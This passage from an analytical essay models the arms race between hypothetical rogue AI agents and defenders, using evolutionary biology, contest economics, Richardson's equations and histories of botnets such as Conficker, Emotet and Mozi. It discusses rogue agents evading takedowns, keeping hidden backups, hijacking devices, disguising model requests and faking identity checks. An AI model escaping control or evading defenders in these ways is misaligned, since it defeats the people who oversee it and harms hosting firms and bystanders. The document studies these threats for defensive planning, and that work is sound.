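Dividing by *L* gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss, ln(kL)/(kL), where kL is the amount that the first dollar of spending saves. This share peaks at 1/e, when kL = e. If the first dollar saves $2.72, an organisation with an expected loss of $1 million should spend about $368,000, which leaves an expected loss of the same size. If the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the organisation should spend nothing.

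In this example, the best amount for the defender to spend rises much more slowly than the stake. If the expected loss grows tenfold to $10 million and *k* stays the same, the best amount rises by a factor of only 3.3, from $368,000 to about $1.2 million.

The 37% limit does not hold for every kind of protection. For example, a single purchase costing $900,000 would be worth making if it removed the entire risk of losing $1 million. The model also leaves out how the attacker would respond. If rogue agents soon found a way round a new defence, the defence would be worth less than the calculation suggests.

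A larger problem is that defenders usually count only their own losses. Suppose that rogue agents on a hosting company's servers cost the company $1 million in expectation and other people $9 million. With the figures above, the company would spend $368,000, which is best for itself but leaves other people badly protected. Spending about $1.2 million would be best for everyone together.

Harm spread over many victims can weaken the defence further. Suppose an agent with $1,000 at stake threatens 1,000 victims, who would each lose $1,000. A unit of effort costs everyone the same, and any effort against the agent protects every victim. Under the contest formula, a single defender who stood to lose the whole $1 million would have a 99.9% chance of winning. But when the victims decide separately, each weighs the cost of another unit of effort against the benefit to its own $1,000, given what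 the others are already doing. Together they make only as much effort as one victim would alone, so the agent wins half the time.

Economists call this *free riding*, because each victim benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. The victims jointly have a thousand times as much at stake as the agent but do no better than a single opponent with the same stake as the agent. Rogue copies might free ride less if they all wanted to complete the same task, since each would value the others' success as its own. Liability rules or pooled defences could reduce free riding among defenders.

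### Acting before the damage

Planners can act on a threat before it harms them, which natural selection cannot do. Rabbits evolve better ways to escape foxes only after foxes have caught some of them. Hendrycks notes that better preparation could have saved many lives in the COVID-19 pandemic, and recommends planning for many possible AI disasters even though some will never happen. He also notes that people are often not inclined to think about uncommon risks, so defenders may fail to use their ability to plan.

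Foresight matters most when rare incidents cause most of the damage. In the earlier example, one incident in a thousand accounted for 91% of the average loss, so a planner who knew the figures could spend most of the security budget on that type of incident. But planners respond to their estimate of the stakes, which may also be too high. Boudry gives the example of countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused.

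Defenders can also accept a risk now to learn something useful later. Li and Zhu discuss a defender that suspects an intruder on one of its computers. Cutting the computer off immediately would limit the damage but might reveal that the defender had noticed. The defender could instead let the intruder continue in a controlled environment and find out what it wanted. Agents can plan ahead too, as one did when it made its "ZZZ" backup page on the German-language wiki.

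Human history with predators suggests that planning can overcome a difference in stakes. Queller and Strassmann write that human cultural evolution has largely defeated our predators, which could not evolve fast enough to counter guns, traps and poisons. A wolf hunting a farmer's sheep risks its life, while the farmer risks only the sheep, so on a simple reading of the life-dinner principle, the wolves should have got ahead. But farmers could adopt a better gun or trap within a single wolf generation.

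Pathogens and pests have been harder to defeat because they evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Bacteria cannot plan, but their populations are so large that some may resist a drug before anyone uses it. If one bacterium in a billion is resistant, an infection of ten billion contains about ten that the drug will not kill, and their descendants can replace the rest.

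Rogue agents could multiply quickly, as bacteria do, and plan, as people do. A few thousand agents would be much less likely than billions of bacteria to include a variant that already resisted a new defence, so they would depend more on working out a response. Agents also need servers, models and often money, and people control much of the supply. A hosting company could decide now, before any rogue agent rents a server, how to recognise and investigate servers that make frequent calls to language models.

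## Who escalated in past fights with worms, botnets and spam?

The nearest precedent for a fight with rogue agents is the fight against *malware*, software that people write to damage or misuse other people's computers. A *worm* is malware that copies itself between computers over a network. A *botnet* is a group of infected computers that one operator controls and may use to send spam, steal passwords or install more malware for paying customers. Defenders try to find and dismantle botnets, much as they would try to find and delete rogue agents.

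When the people who run a botnet lose it, they lose a business and may go to prison if the police find them, but they do not die. Both sides plan and budget, so these fights are better evidence about how planners respond to stakes than about natural selection.

### What spam earned and what it cost

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, spammers earned about $8 million in total, and defenders spent more than $100 for every dollar spammers made.

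The world as a whole therefore had far more to lose from spam than spammers had to gain, yet it did not get rid of them. This is consistent with the life-dinner principle, because a typical spammer's livelihood was at stake while a typical recipient stood to lose very little. About two billion people used the internet in 2010, so $1 billion comes to 50 cents each, whereas a small group shared the $2.7 million.

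Heavy spending doesn't show that defenders were losing, because filters stop most spam before anybody reads it, and losses might have been much larger without them. But sending another million messages costs a spammer very little, so a tiny success rate can be enough, as it is for some predators. Defenders can therefore stop nearly every message and pay most of the costs without getting rid of spammers.

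Anderson and colleagues concluded that societies should spend less on protection such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. They reached broadly the same conclusion in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), adding that governments were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure other criminals use.

Defenders who do go after that infrastructure may not have the money to continue. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, authorities took down the servers that controlled Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, in late 2008. The infected computers were programmed to look for new instructions at a series of domains (internet names such as example.com). FireEye, a security company, registered those domains before the operators could, but after about two weeks it could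 no longer fund the registrations and the operators regained control.

FireEye was paying to protect everyone who received Srizbi's spam, so others could benefit without contributing. The company lost little by giving up, while the operators got their whole business back.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared on 21 November 2008. Microsoft had issued a patch for the weakness it exploited four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. The worm infected millions of computers. Each day, they all generated the same new list of 250 random-looking domains and tried to contact them. Conficker's author (or authors) could work out the list in advance, register one of the domains and use it to send new instructions.

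Researchers soon worked out the lists too and began registering the domains first. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten point out in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that the defenders had to block every domain on the list every day, because the attackers needed only one. A small company called Support Intelligence did much of the early work at its own expense. Piscitello reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) that others involved thought this "fundamentally unsustainable".

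The defenders remembered how the effort against Srizbi had ended. In February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, waived its fees, and most companies that register domains charged nothing. Many members had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends.

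The author released five main versions in under five months.

| Version | First seen | Domains generated per day | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | Spread through the weakness in Windows |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | Also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords; disabled antivirus software |
| B++ | February 2009 | 250 | Could receive updates without contacting a domain |
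| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 | Infected computers could update one another |
| E | April 2009 | None | Installed a program that sold fake antivirus software |

The author made several of these changes in response to defenders. Version A located computers using a file on an outside website, and after researchers cut off access to the file, version B carried its own copy. The Working Group announced itself on 12 February, and B++ appeared four days later. Researchers at SRI International called version C "a direct retort" to the blocking of domains. The author also kept up with research, as version B used a cryptographic method that had been public for less than eleven weeks.

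The increase from 250 domains to 50,000 gave the defenders 200 times as many to block, but it helped the author much less. A computer with version A or B tried all 250 domains each day, while one with version C tried only 500 of its 50,000. Suppose that defenders missed one domain in 10,000 and the author registered every one they missed. A computer would then reach the author about once every 40 days with the short list and once every 20 days with the long one. The author would gain more if the extra work also caused the defenders to miss a larger share of the domains.

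More mistakes were likely because over 100 registries around the world now managed the domains, and some would not block a domain without a court order. Piscitello concludes that this kind of blocking does not scale. Some members of the Working Group thought the long list was a decoy, meant to keep the group busy while infected computers updated one another directly.

Errors in March let the author reach part of the botnet, and nearly a million computers moved to version C. But by 1 April, when version C began using the long list, the Working Group had blocked all the domains on it. A week later, the author used the direct connections between computers to install the fake antivirus program, apparently on behalf of another criminal group. The Rendon Group knew of no further versions. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people associated with the fake antivirus business, which had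 taken $72 million.

It isn't obvious which side had more at stake. Conficker used so little computing power that many owners of infected computers had no reason to notice it, and the volunteers who fought it had little of their own to lose. They feared an attack on the internet's infrastructure, which never came.

The author stood to lose a valuable botnet and perhaps his or her freedom, since Microsoft was offering $250,000 for information leading to an arrest and conviction. Yet The Rendon Group observed that the author did not seem to have tried as hard as possible, and suggested that the attention might have frightened him or her. Greater danger from foxes favours faster rabbits, because a rabbit that stops running dies. But a criminal may be safer stopping, so a greater danger of prison can reduce the criminal's effort.

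Once the defenders had cut the worm's author off, they had much less reason to continue. Volunteers had worked through weekends to prevent a possible catastrophe, but hardly anybody worked as hard to remove a nuisance. A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B were still on between five and thirteen million computers. After six years, Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infected computers that the attackers had long since abandoned. Their comparison of 62 countries showed no visible benefit from national centres that helped people clean up their computers. Clean-up seemed to be even slower than the replacement of computers that ran Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth contacting customers about.

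### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole bank details. Its operators later turned it into a service that let other criminals into infected computers, for example to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. According to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021), the group moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. The $10.5 million covers only one platform and doesn't separate income from other transfers, so it isn't the group's profit.

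Emotet's victims lost far more than the group behind it spent on infrastructure in two years. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. One school district in North Carolina lost over $1.4 million, nearly three times that spending, and had no network for about two weeks.

Investigators spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers before authorities in eight countries moved against them in January 2021. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how the authorities took control of the infrastructure and shut it down from the inside. They also replaced the malware on some servers with their own file. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers since April 2020. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update,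 and it cut them off from the operators. On 25 April 2021, the authorities used their access to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers.

Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after its takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions of Emotet on computers it had already infected. TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) report that defenders removed 94% of its core servers in October 2020, yet it was the most common malware in the world in May, June and September 2021.

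Rabbits would die out if foxes caught them all, but Emotet survived the deletion of nearly every copy. It survived because the people behind it still had the code, the skill to improve it and business partners willing to help.

The operators returned with a new encryption scheme and rearranged code that took analysts longer to understand, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023), the research site of the security company ESET. They also added two components that collected details about each infected computer, which helped them tell real victims from researchers' test machines. Another new component stole credit card details from the Chrome browser.

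These changes did not save Emotet's business when it lost its main way of spreading, which was Word and Excel documents containing *macros* (small programs that run inside a document). In July 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet, and Emotet infections fell sharply. Microsoft had first made this change in April but withdrew it after complaints from honest customers, whom it also inconvenienced. Emotet's operators tried other types of file, ran three small campaigns in March 2023 and then went quiet. In July 2023, WeLiveSecurity wrote that the most likely reason was that they had not found an equally effective way to infect people, though it could not rule out a break or a change of ownership.

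Emotet's operators adapted more often than the defenders, but Microsoft's one change probably did more lasting damage than the takedown. The change made it harder for Emotet to find new victims, while most of the operators' work on encryption and concealment was meant to help it survive takedowns. A rogue agent that was very good at hiding could fail in the same way if it lost its source of money or computing power.

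### Lumma Stealer

Lumma Stealer steals passwords and other data, and its operators provide it to other criminals as a service. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025. With a court order, Microsoft then had about 2,300 domains taken down or blocked. On 19 May the US government seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after, according to the Justice Department (2025).

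Lumma's activity was close to normal within two months, despite the quick second seizure. SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* explains that the operators could rebuild much sooner because the authorities had failed to seize Lumma's central server. The operators also moved some of their work to a hosting company in Russia. The security company Trend Micro (2025) saw only a slight dip in May in the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted.

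Later that year, someone published the alleged identities of Lumma's core members. Trend Micro (2025) reports that activity then declined markedly, with many customers moving to the rival services Vidar and StealC. In late October activity rose again, and the malware had begun to collect identifying details of its victims' browsers. Exposing a few people seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domains did, although the evidence comes mainly from one company. Potential victims may have gained little, because Lumma's customers could steal their passwords with a rival program.

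Police have also begun to put more pressure on individuals. In May 2025, Operation Endgame, an international campaign against ransomware suppliers, led to arrest warrants for 20 people, and German authorities put 18 suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list, according to Spamhaus, a group that tracks spam and malware. A warrant has limited effect if the suspect lives in a country that will not enforce it, but it makes foreign travel riskier.

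### A botnet without an operator

Emotet and Lumma depended on people who kept improving them, but Mozi has continued without anyone improving it. Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that spread from 2019 through weak passwords and known flaws. Each infected device can pass the malware on without a central server. In 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a replacement program meant to shut Mozi down, and many people thought it was finished.

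Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the Mozi botnet for ten months in 2025 and found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day (*MoZombie*). Earlier studies had found similar numbers in 2019 and 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so Mozi has to infect thousands of devices a day to stay the same size. A few long-lived devices help hold the network together. Only 83 devices were active throughout the measurements of the network, but 71% of the others had at least one of these 83 in their contact lists.

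Mozi was not adapting. Mohammed and colleagues found five variants of the malware, none of them new, and the most recent flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mozi copied itself without changes, so selection could do little except change the relative numbers of the five variants. Infections at one internet provider in Pakistan rose from 4 to 1,014 in the autumn of 2025, probably because people had connected more old, vulnerable devices.

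Nobody on Mozi's side has anything at stake, and the owners of infected devices often have no reason to notice the infection. Mozi persists because defenders neglect it and new victims keep appearing. Rogue agents could also persist for years without getting ahead in an arms race, or even taking part in one.

### How rogue agents would differ

These cases probably make takedowns look less effective than they are. Researchers write more about botnets that return or persist than about those that defenders shut down in the first week, so we cannot use the cases to estimate how often defenders fail. They are more useful for explaining why particular takedowns failed, and some of those reasons would not apply to rogue agents.

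Defenders could not arrest a rogue agent or embarrass it by publishing its identity, so they would lose their most effective threat. Conficker's author could walk away, and Emotet's operators could retire on their savings or find other work. A rogue agent might also decide to stop, but selection would make such agents rarer, along with any others that don't protect themselves.

Cutting the operator off from the infected computers would not work against rogue AI either. Conficker's copies could spread by themselves but could not invent new ways to spread, and after the Working Group blocked the domains, they mostly waited for instructions. Each rogue agent would carry its own plans and could look for new methods. Blocking communication between copies would stop them from sharing what they had learned, but each could keep working. If every copy in a population like Mozi's could look for new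 flaws and change its own files, the population would be much harder to contain than any of these botnets.

On the other hand, a rogue lineage has no operators elsewhere to rebuild it. Emotet returned after the mass uninstallation because its operators were outside the botnet and still free. If defenders deleted every copy of a rogue agent, including backups, the lineage would die unless a person had kept the files and released it again. But a surviving copy could rebuild the lineage, as Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet.

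Rogue agents would also be more conspicuous and need more resources. Conficker could remain on a computer for years partly because it used so few of the computer's resources. Even a small model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes, which is more memory than most home routers have. An agent that rents its model needs a supplier willing to serve it. Conficker's author could choose from 50,000 domains a day, but far fewer companies offer models that can run a capable agent. This advantage for defenders would shrink as small models improved, or if agents could keep stealing access to large ones.

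Defenders might also find more allies. Criminals can often operate from countries that don't pursue them, as long as their victims live elsewhere. A government that tolerates such people may have less reason to tolerate agents that nobody controls and that might attack its own citizens. The response to Conficker is somewhat encouraging. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the worm's .cn domains within days, and most of the national registries that the Working Group approached also cooperated. But this cooperation covered only one worm for a limited time, and by late 2009 some registries had said they would stop blocking version C's domains, partly because of the time and money it took.

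## Does a race of mutual adaptation end in stalemate?

The operators of the Emotet botnet and the investigators pursuing them kept changing their methods for years, and for most of that time neither side defeated the other. In a stalemate between rogue agents and defenders, both sides might keep adapting without either gaining much advantage (Red Queen dynamics), or both might stop adapting because further improvement would not be worth the effort.

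### Extinction at a constant rate

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods. If so, a group's chance of dying out would not depend on how long it had existed. If half of 1,000 genera (groups of closely related species) died out in 10 million years, about half of the remaining 500 would die out in the next 10 million.

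This is surprising if species become better adapted over time, because older ones should then be harder to kill off. Van Valen argued that a species' competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so its surroundings get worse as fast as it improves. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, quotes him as writing that "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) points out that he was writing about extinction, and that other biologists later adapted the idea to evolution within populations.

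The evidence for constant extinction is mixed. Žliobaitė found the pattern among species in each of the six largest orders of fossil mammals. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found it among insects in stable periods, but older lineages were more likely to die out during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* found a similar change among dinosaurs in their last ten million years. Van Valen himself warned in *Taxonomic survivorship curves* (1979) that the usual method of analysis gives biased results when groups typically last for a sizeable part of the period under study.

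Older marine genera have generally been more likely to survive extinction events. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this could happen even if no genus became tougher. Suppose that half of 100 genera have a 50% chance of dying out in each period and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first period, 30% of them die out. After three periods, most of the fragile ones are gone, and the survivors' average risk has fallen to 16%. Tikhonov and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the fossil record, and letting toughness change with age hardly improved the fit.

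Rogue lineages could produce the same pattern. If defenders delete the easily found lineages first, those that have lasted for years will be hard to delete, even if none of them has ever changed. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that a lineage is adapting.

A constant extinction rate would not prove Van Valen's explanation, because accidents that struck species at random would produce the same rate. But his more general idea, that conflict between species can keep both evolving, doesn't depend on the fossil pattern, and biologists have tested it on living species.

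### Fluctuation, escalation and chase

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three modes of Red Queen dynamics. In the *fluctuating* mode, an attacker succeeds if its type matches its victim's. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which makes that type rarer and gives rare types an advantage. Once a rare type has become common, the parasites adapt to it, and an older type may return. Queller and Strassmann cite evidence of such cycles from tests on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a parasitic bacterium, using samples of both preserved in layers of pond sediment from different periods.

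Defenders and rogue agents could get into a similar cycle. If defenders wrote detection rules for the most common version of an agent's text files, rarer versions would spread, and defenders would then write rules for those. An old version could return only if defenders had dropped the rules against it, perhaps because every rule uses computing power and blocks some honest customers. If defenders kept all their rules, the agents would need a new version each time.

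In the *escalatory* mode, the side with more of some quality wins. Camellia weevils bore into camellia fruit with their snouts to reach the seeds. Thicker fruit walls favour weevils with longer snouts, which in turn favour camellias with thicker walls. Identity checks could escalate too. A hosting company might ask new customers for a document, then a photograph and then a live video call, while agents became better at faking each. The growth of Conficker's daily list from 250 to 50,000 domains was also an escalation.

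In the *chase* mode, victims evolve away from the traits their attackers are good at exploiting, and the attackers evolve to catch up. Victims can change in many ways, so neither side just needs more of one quality. Crossbills eat the seeds of lodgepole pines, and the shapes of the birds' bills and the trees' cones have diverged from place to place. A rogue agent might move from rented servers to hijacked television boxes, or disguise its requests to a language model as those of a customer-service program. Defenders would have to work out what to look for each time. Planning should help agents most in a chase, because they could make several changes at once that would each be useless alone.

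The same two opponents can escalate at one scale and fluctuate at another. Comparisons of distant populations suggest that wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it have escalated, but within a single population, the types of resistance and infection fluctuate. Similarly, identity checks might become stricter across the hosting industry while each company keeps adding and dropping its own detection rules.

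### Whether both sides need equal selection

In theoretical models, conflicts between enemies sustain Red Queen dynamics most readily when selection is about equally strong on both sides. Because of the life-dinner principle, Brockhurst and colleagues expect less potential for such dynamics between many predators and their prey, except when the prey is dangerous. By this reasoning, a strong life-dinner imbalance makes a lasting stalemate between rogue agents and defenders less likely, because the side under stronger selection should get ahead.

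However, an imbalance in selection can shrink as one side gets further ahead. In the earlier example of a thousand rogue copies, takedowns caused 20% of the losses, while rogue AI caused 2% of the replacements of security tools. Suppose the agents became so good at hiding that takedowns fell from 50 a week to 5, while the other 200 losses stayed the same. Takedowns would then cause only 2.4% of losses, and selection would be almost equally strong on the two sides, even though the tools had not improved. The model of running speeds settled in a similar way, often with one species ahead. A difference in stakes may therefore determine which side leads in a stalemate, but it need not prevent the stalemate.

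The two sides don't have to be alike in other ways either. In *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017) note that models need some ecological asymmetry to produce evolutionary oscillations. In their model, three strains of bacteria inhibit one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The strains' traits often kept oscillating when the strains responded strongly to one another, but evolution stopped when they responded weakly.

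### How races end

Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from doing so. Both may reach a compromise that neither gains by leaving, or the race may cycle endlessly. Brockhurst and colleagues add that two species usually interact for only a limited time, so one may also leave the race.

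Extinction is a much greater danger for a rogue lineage than for defenders as a group, because other defenders would replace any that went bankrupt. A side can also destroy itself by winning, as a parasite does if it wipes out its only host species. Rogue agents that brought down power grids would lose the servers they run on. Natural selection works without foresight, and Dawkins and Krebs suggested that a runaway arms race might hasten a lineage's extinction (quoted in *This Week's Citation Classic*, 2008). Agents that plan ahead might stop in time, if enough of them agreed to.

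A race settles into a stable equilibrium when each side would lose more than it gained by improving further. A bank might stop tightening its checks once the next change would lose more money from honest customers than it saved in fraud. Rogue agents might stop getting better at hiding once further improvement would cost them too much income.

The race can reverse if adaptations remain a burden after the danger has passed. Wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them show patterns consistent with cycles of escalation and retreat in the plants' chemical defences and the insects' ability to cope with them. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that some mismatches between newts' poison and garter snakes' resistance may also be retreats, since a newt gains little from making poison that no longer works. Companies might likewise drop expensive checks when rogue agents become rare, and the agents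 could then return.

Parasites often leave a race by moving to a new host species. Rogue agents could similarly leave well-defended banks for small firms. This would end the race with the banks but start one with the firms, and Brockhurst and colleagues expect selection to be strong on both sides early in a new interaction. The side left behind may also lose its defences. The birds of Guam had apparently lost burdensome defences against predators before the brown tree snake arrived. Defenders who dismantled their checks after deleting the last known rogue agent would be similarly vulnerable if somebody had kept a backup.

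### When escalation settles

In a model of arms races between countries published in 1960, Lewis Fry Richardson set out when escalation settles and when it runs away. Each side adds to its weapons in response to the other's, and cuts back because of the cost of its own. Applied to rogue agents (A) and defenders (D), with effort *x* in place of weapons, the equations are

Rate of change of xA = rA·xD − sA·xA + gA

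Rate of change of xD = rD·xA − sD·xD + gD

Here *r* is how strongly a side reacts to its opponent's effort, *s* is how strongly the cost of its own effort restrains it, and *g* is a constant push that doesn't depend on the opponent. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which the agents' effort would settle:

xA = (sD·gA + rA·gD) / (sA·sD − rA·rD)

The formula for xD is the same with A and D swapped. If both sides have a constant push, their efforts settle only when the product of the two restraints, sA·sD, is greater than the product of the two reactions, rA·rD.

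To see why the products matter, suppose the agents permanently raise their effort by 1. The defenders eventually respond by raising theirs by rD/sD, and the agents then raise theirs by a further (rA/sA)·(rD/sD). If that further increase is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total increase is limited. If it is more than 1, each round is larger than the last.

For example, if both sides have a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a constant push of 1, each side's effort settles at 2, where the reaction (1) and the push (1) balance the restraint (2). If both reactions are 1.2 instead, their product (1.44) exceeds the product of the restraints (1), and each side's effort grows without limit. Starting from zero, it reaches about 32 after ten units of time and 268 after twenty.

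A large difference in stakes can make the race settle. Suppose the agents, with their lives at stake, have a reaction of 3, while the defenders have a reaction of 0.2. Restraint and push are the same as before. The product of the reactions is 0.6, so the agents settle at an effort of 10 and the defenders at 3. The agents stay ahead, but escalation stops because the defenders barely respond to the agents' effort.

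Runaway escalation can also leave relative standing unchanged. With reactions of 2 for the agents and 0.72 for the defenders, the product is again 1.44 and both efforts grow without limit, but the agents' effort settles at about 1.67 times the defenders'.

No budget can grow forever, so a real runaway arms race would eventually have to stop. Richardson's equations also assume that each side reacts in fixed proportion to its opponent, but planners might not react this way. In the Tullock contest, for example, a defender that is far behind reduces its effort when the agent's stake rises.

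### A race with no stable stalemate

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model cyberattackers who use AI agents against banks and other financial firms. Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Richardson's first example. The attackers are not rogue agents, but the model could also describe a rogue population whose abilities grow.

The model separates detection from prevention. Detection has to keep up with the attackers' current capability, so it takes more resources as that capability grows. Prevention removes something that attackers could exploit. For example, if a bank's software has no authority to make large irreversible payments, no attacker who hijacks it can make them either, however capable.

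In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical example, detection costs 0.5 a year at first, and future costs count for 10% less with each year of delay. If the attackers don't improve, the total cost of detection in today's money is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If their capability grows by 9% a year, the total is 0.5/(0.1 − 0.09), or 50, and at 10% no finite budget is enough. Removing a dangerous power costs 2 in every case. The attackers' advantage therefore compounds against defenders who rely on detection. Nagaraj and Lee caution that the two measures have different benefits, because detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm.

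This result depends on the price of detection staying the same. In the model, the defenders' own capability does not grow separately, although better AI should help them too. If the price of detecting an attacker of a given capability fell by 9% a year while attackers improved by 9%, the total would stay at 5.

Not every dangerous power can be removed outright. For the rest, defenders build up a stock of partial prevention, *P*, which slows the growth of the attackers' capability, *C*:

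Rate of change of C = C·(μ·exp(−θP) − δ)

Rate of change of P = π − ξ·C

Without prevention, capability would grow at the rate μ − δ. θ is how much each unit of prevention slows that growth, π is how much prevention defenders add per unit of time, and ξ is how quickly capable attackers open up new weaknesses. With μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, neither *C* nor *P* changes if *C* is exactly 0.6 and *P* is about 1.61.

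This balance is unstable. If *C* starts at 0.7 instead, attackers open weaknesses faster than defenders close them, so *P* falls. Lower prevention lets capability grow faster, which makes prevention fall faster, until there is none left. If *C* starts at 0.5, the same feedback favours the defenders and the danger shrinks towards zero. Nearly every starting point leads to either containment or a runaway, and small early differences can determine which one occurs.

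In the model of running speeds, a lead weakens selection on the side that is ahead, so the gap stops growing, whereas in Nagaraj and Lee's model, a lead makes it easier to get further ahead. Rogue AI might have both kinds of feedback. Agents that stole more computing power could use it to look for more flaws, but a larger population of agents would also attract more attention and compete with each other for victims.

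The outcome also depends on how defenders respond. In the model, they add 0.3 units of prevention per unit of time, however dangerous the attackers become. If they also added more than 0.5 units for every unit of attacker capability, they would always close weaknesses faster than attackers could open them, and would eventually contain the attackers. Defenders who wait for serious damage before spending more might not react that strongly.

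Nagaraj and Lee also consider attackers who choose how much to invest in their capability. With θ = 1, an extra unit of prevention cuts the danger from a given level of capability by 63%. It also cuts the attackers' investment by 63%, because attacks now bring smaller returns. The two effects together reduce the harm by 86%. This result applies only to attackers who weigh what they invest against what they expect to gain.

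Nagaraj and Lee's model shows that mutual adaptation need not end in stalemate, but it does not estimate how likely a runaway is. Its parameters are all illustrative, and the growth rate of attackers' capability, which determines much of the outcome, is unknown.

### Level standing and rising costs

Two sides can stay evenly matched for years while both spend more and more. In a Tullock contest between an agent and a defender with equal costs and $1,000 at stake each, both spend $250 and each wins half the time. If the stakes rise to $10,000 each, both spend $2,500. Total spending rises from $500 to $5,000, but each side still wins half the time, so a graph of success rates would show no change.

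Queller and Strassmann make this point about conflicts in general. Even an organism that is winning may devote a lot of its resources to weapons and defences and give up valuable opportunities. They compare this to theft, in which people lose what thieves take but also pay for locks, alarms, guards, police and prisons, and avoid places where they might be robbed.

Bystanders may bear much of the burden of a race with rogue AI. Honest customers, for example, have to pass the checks meant to catch agents. If a billion people each spent 20 seconds a month proving they were human, they would lose about 5.6 million hours a month in total. The companies that imposed the checks would have little reason to consider that lost time unless customers left.

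A stalemate also benefits rogue agents more than defenders. If a rogue population loses 250 copies a week and replaces all of them, it has survived. Defenders who were trying to eliminate it have failed, and they have to keep working just to keep it from growing.

Even a steady stalemate may end by chance. Suppose that every year defenders have a 10% chance of deleting the whole population of rogue agents, and the population has a 2% chance of growing beyond anyone's control. About one in six such stalemates would eventually end with the agents out of control. If defenders raised their chance to 20% a year, about one in eleven would end that way.

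## What do experiments with coevolving microbes and programs show?

Success rates alone cannot show whether a stalemate exists because both sides are improving or because neither is. To find out, researchers would have to match opponents from different times, such as this year's agents against last year's defences. They can run similar matches with microbes and computer programs, though not between a modern gazelle and a prehistoric cheetah.

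### Opponents from the freezer

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* is a soil bacterium, and phi-2 is a virus that attacks it. The virus attaches to molecules on the cell's surface and injects its genes. The cell then produces new viruses, which kill it when they burst out. Both species multiply quickly and in huge numbers, so researchers can watch them evolve within days. They grow the two together in a tube of liquid, moving a small sample to fresh liquid every two days and freezing another. Brockhurst (2010), in *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution*, calls the frozen samples a "living fossil record", because the microbes revive when they thaw.

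In a *time-shift experiment*, researchers test bacteria from one date against viruses from earlier, the same and later dates, and do the same for viruses. Suppose week-1 viruses infect 50% of week-1 bacteria and week-3 viruses infect 50% of week-3 bacteria, so neither side appears to have gained. If week-3 viruses infect 90% of week-1 bacteria, and week-1 viruses infect only 10% of week-3 bacteria, both sides have improved greatly. Escalation produces this pattern. In a fluctuating race, microbes may instead do best against opponents from their own time and worse against both older and newer ones.

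Brockhurst and others ran such tests on several weeks of evolution and found escalation. Later viruses nearly always infected more bacteria than earlier ones, and later bacteria nearly always resisted more viruses. Some mutations shortened the fibres that the viruses use to attach to bacteria, which presumably let them reach deeper into the cell's surface.

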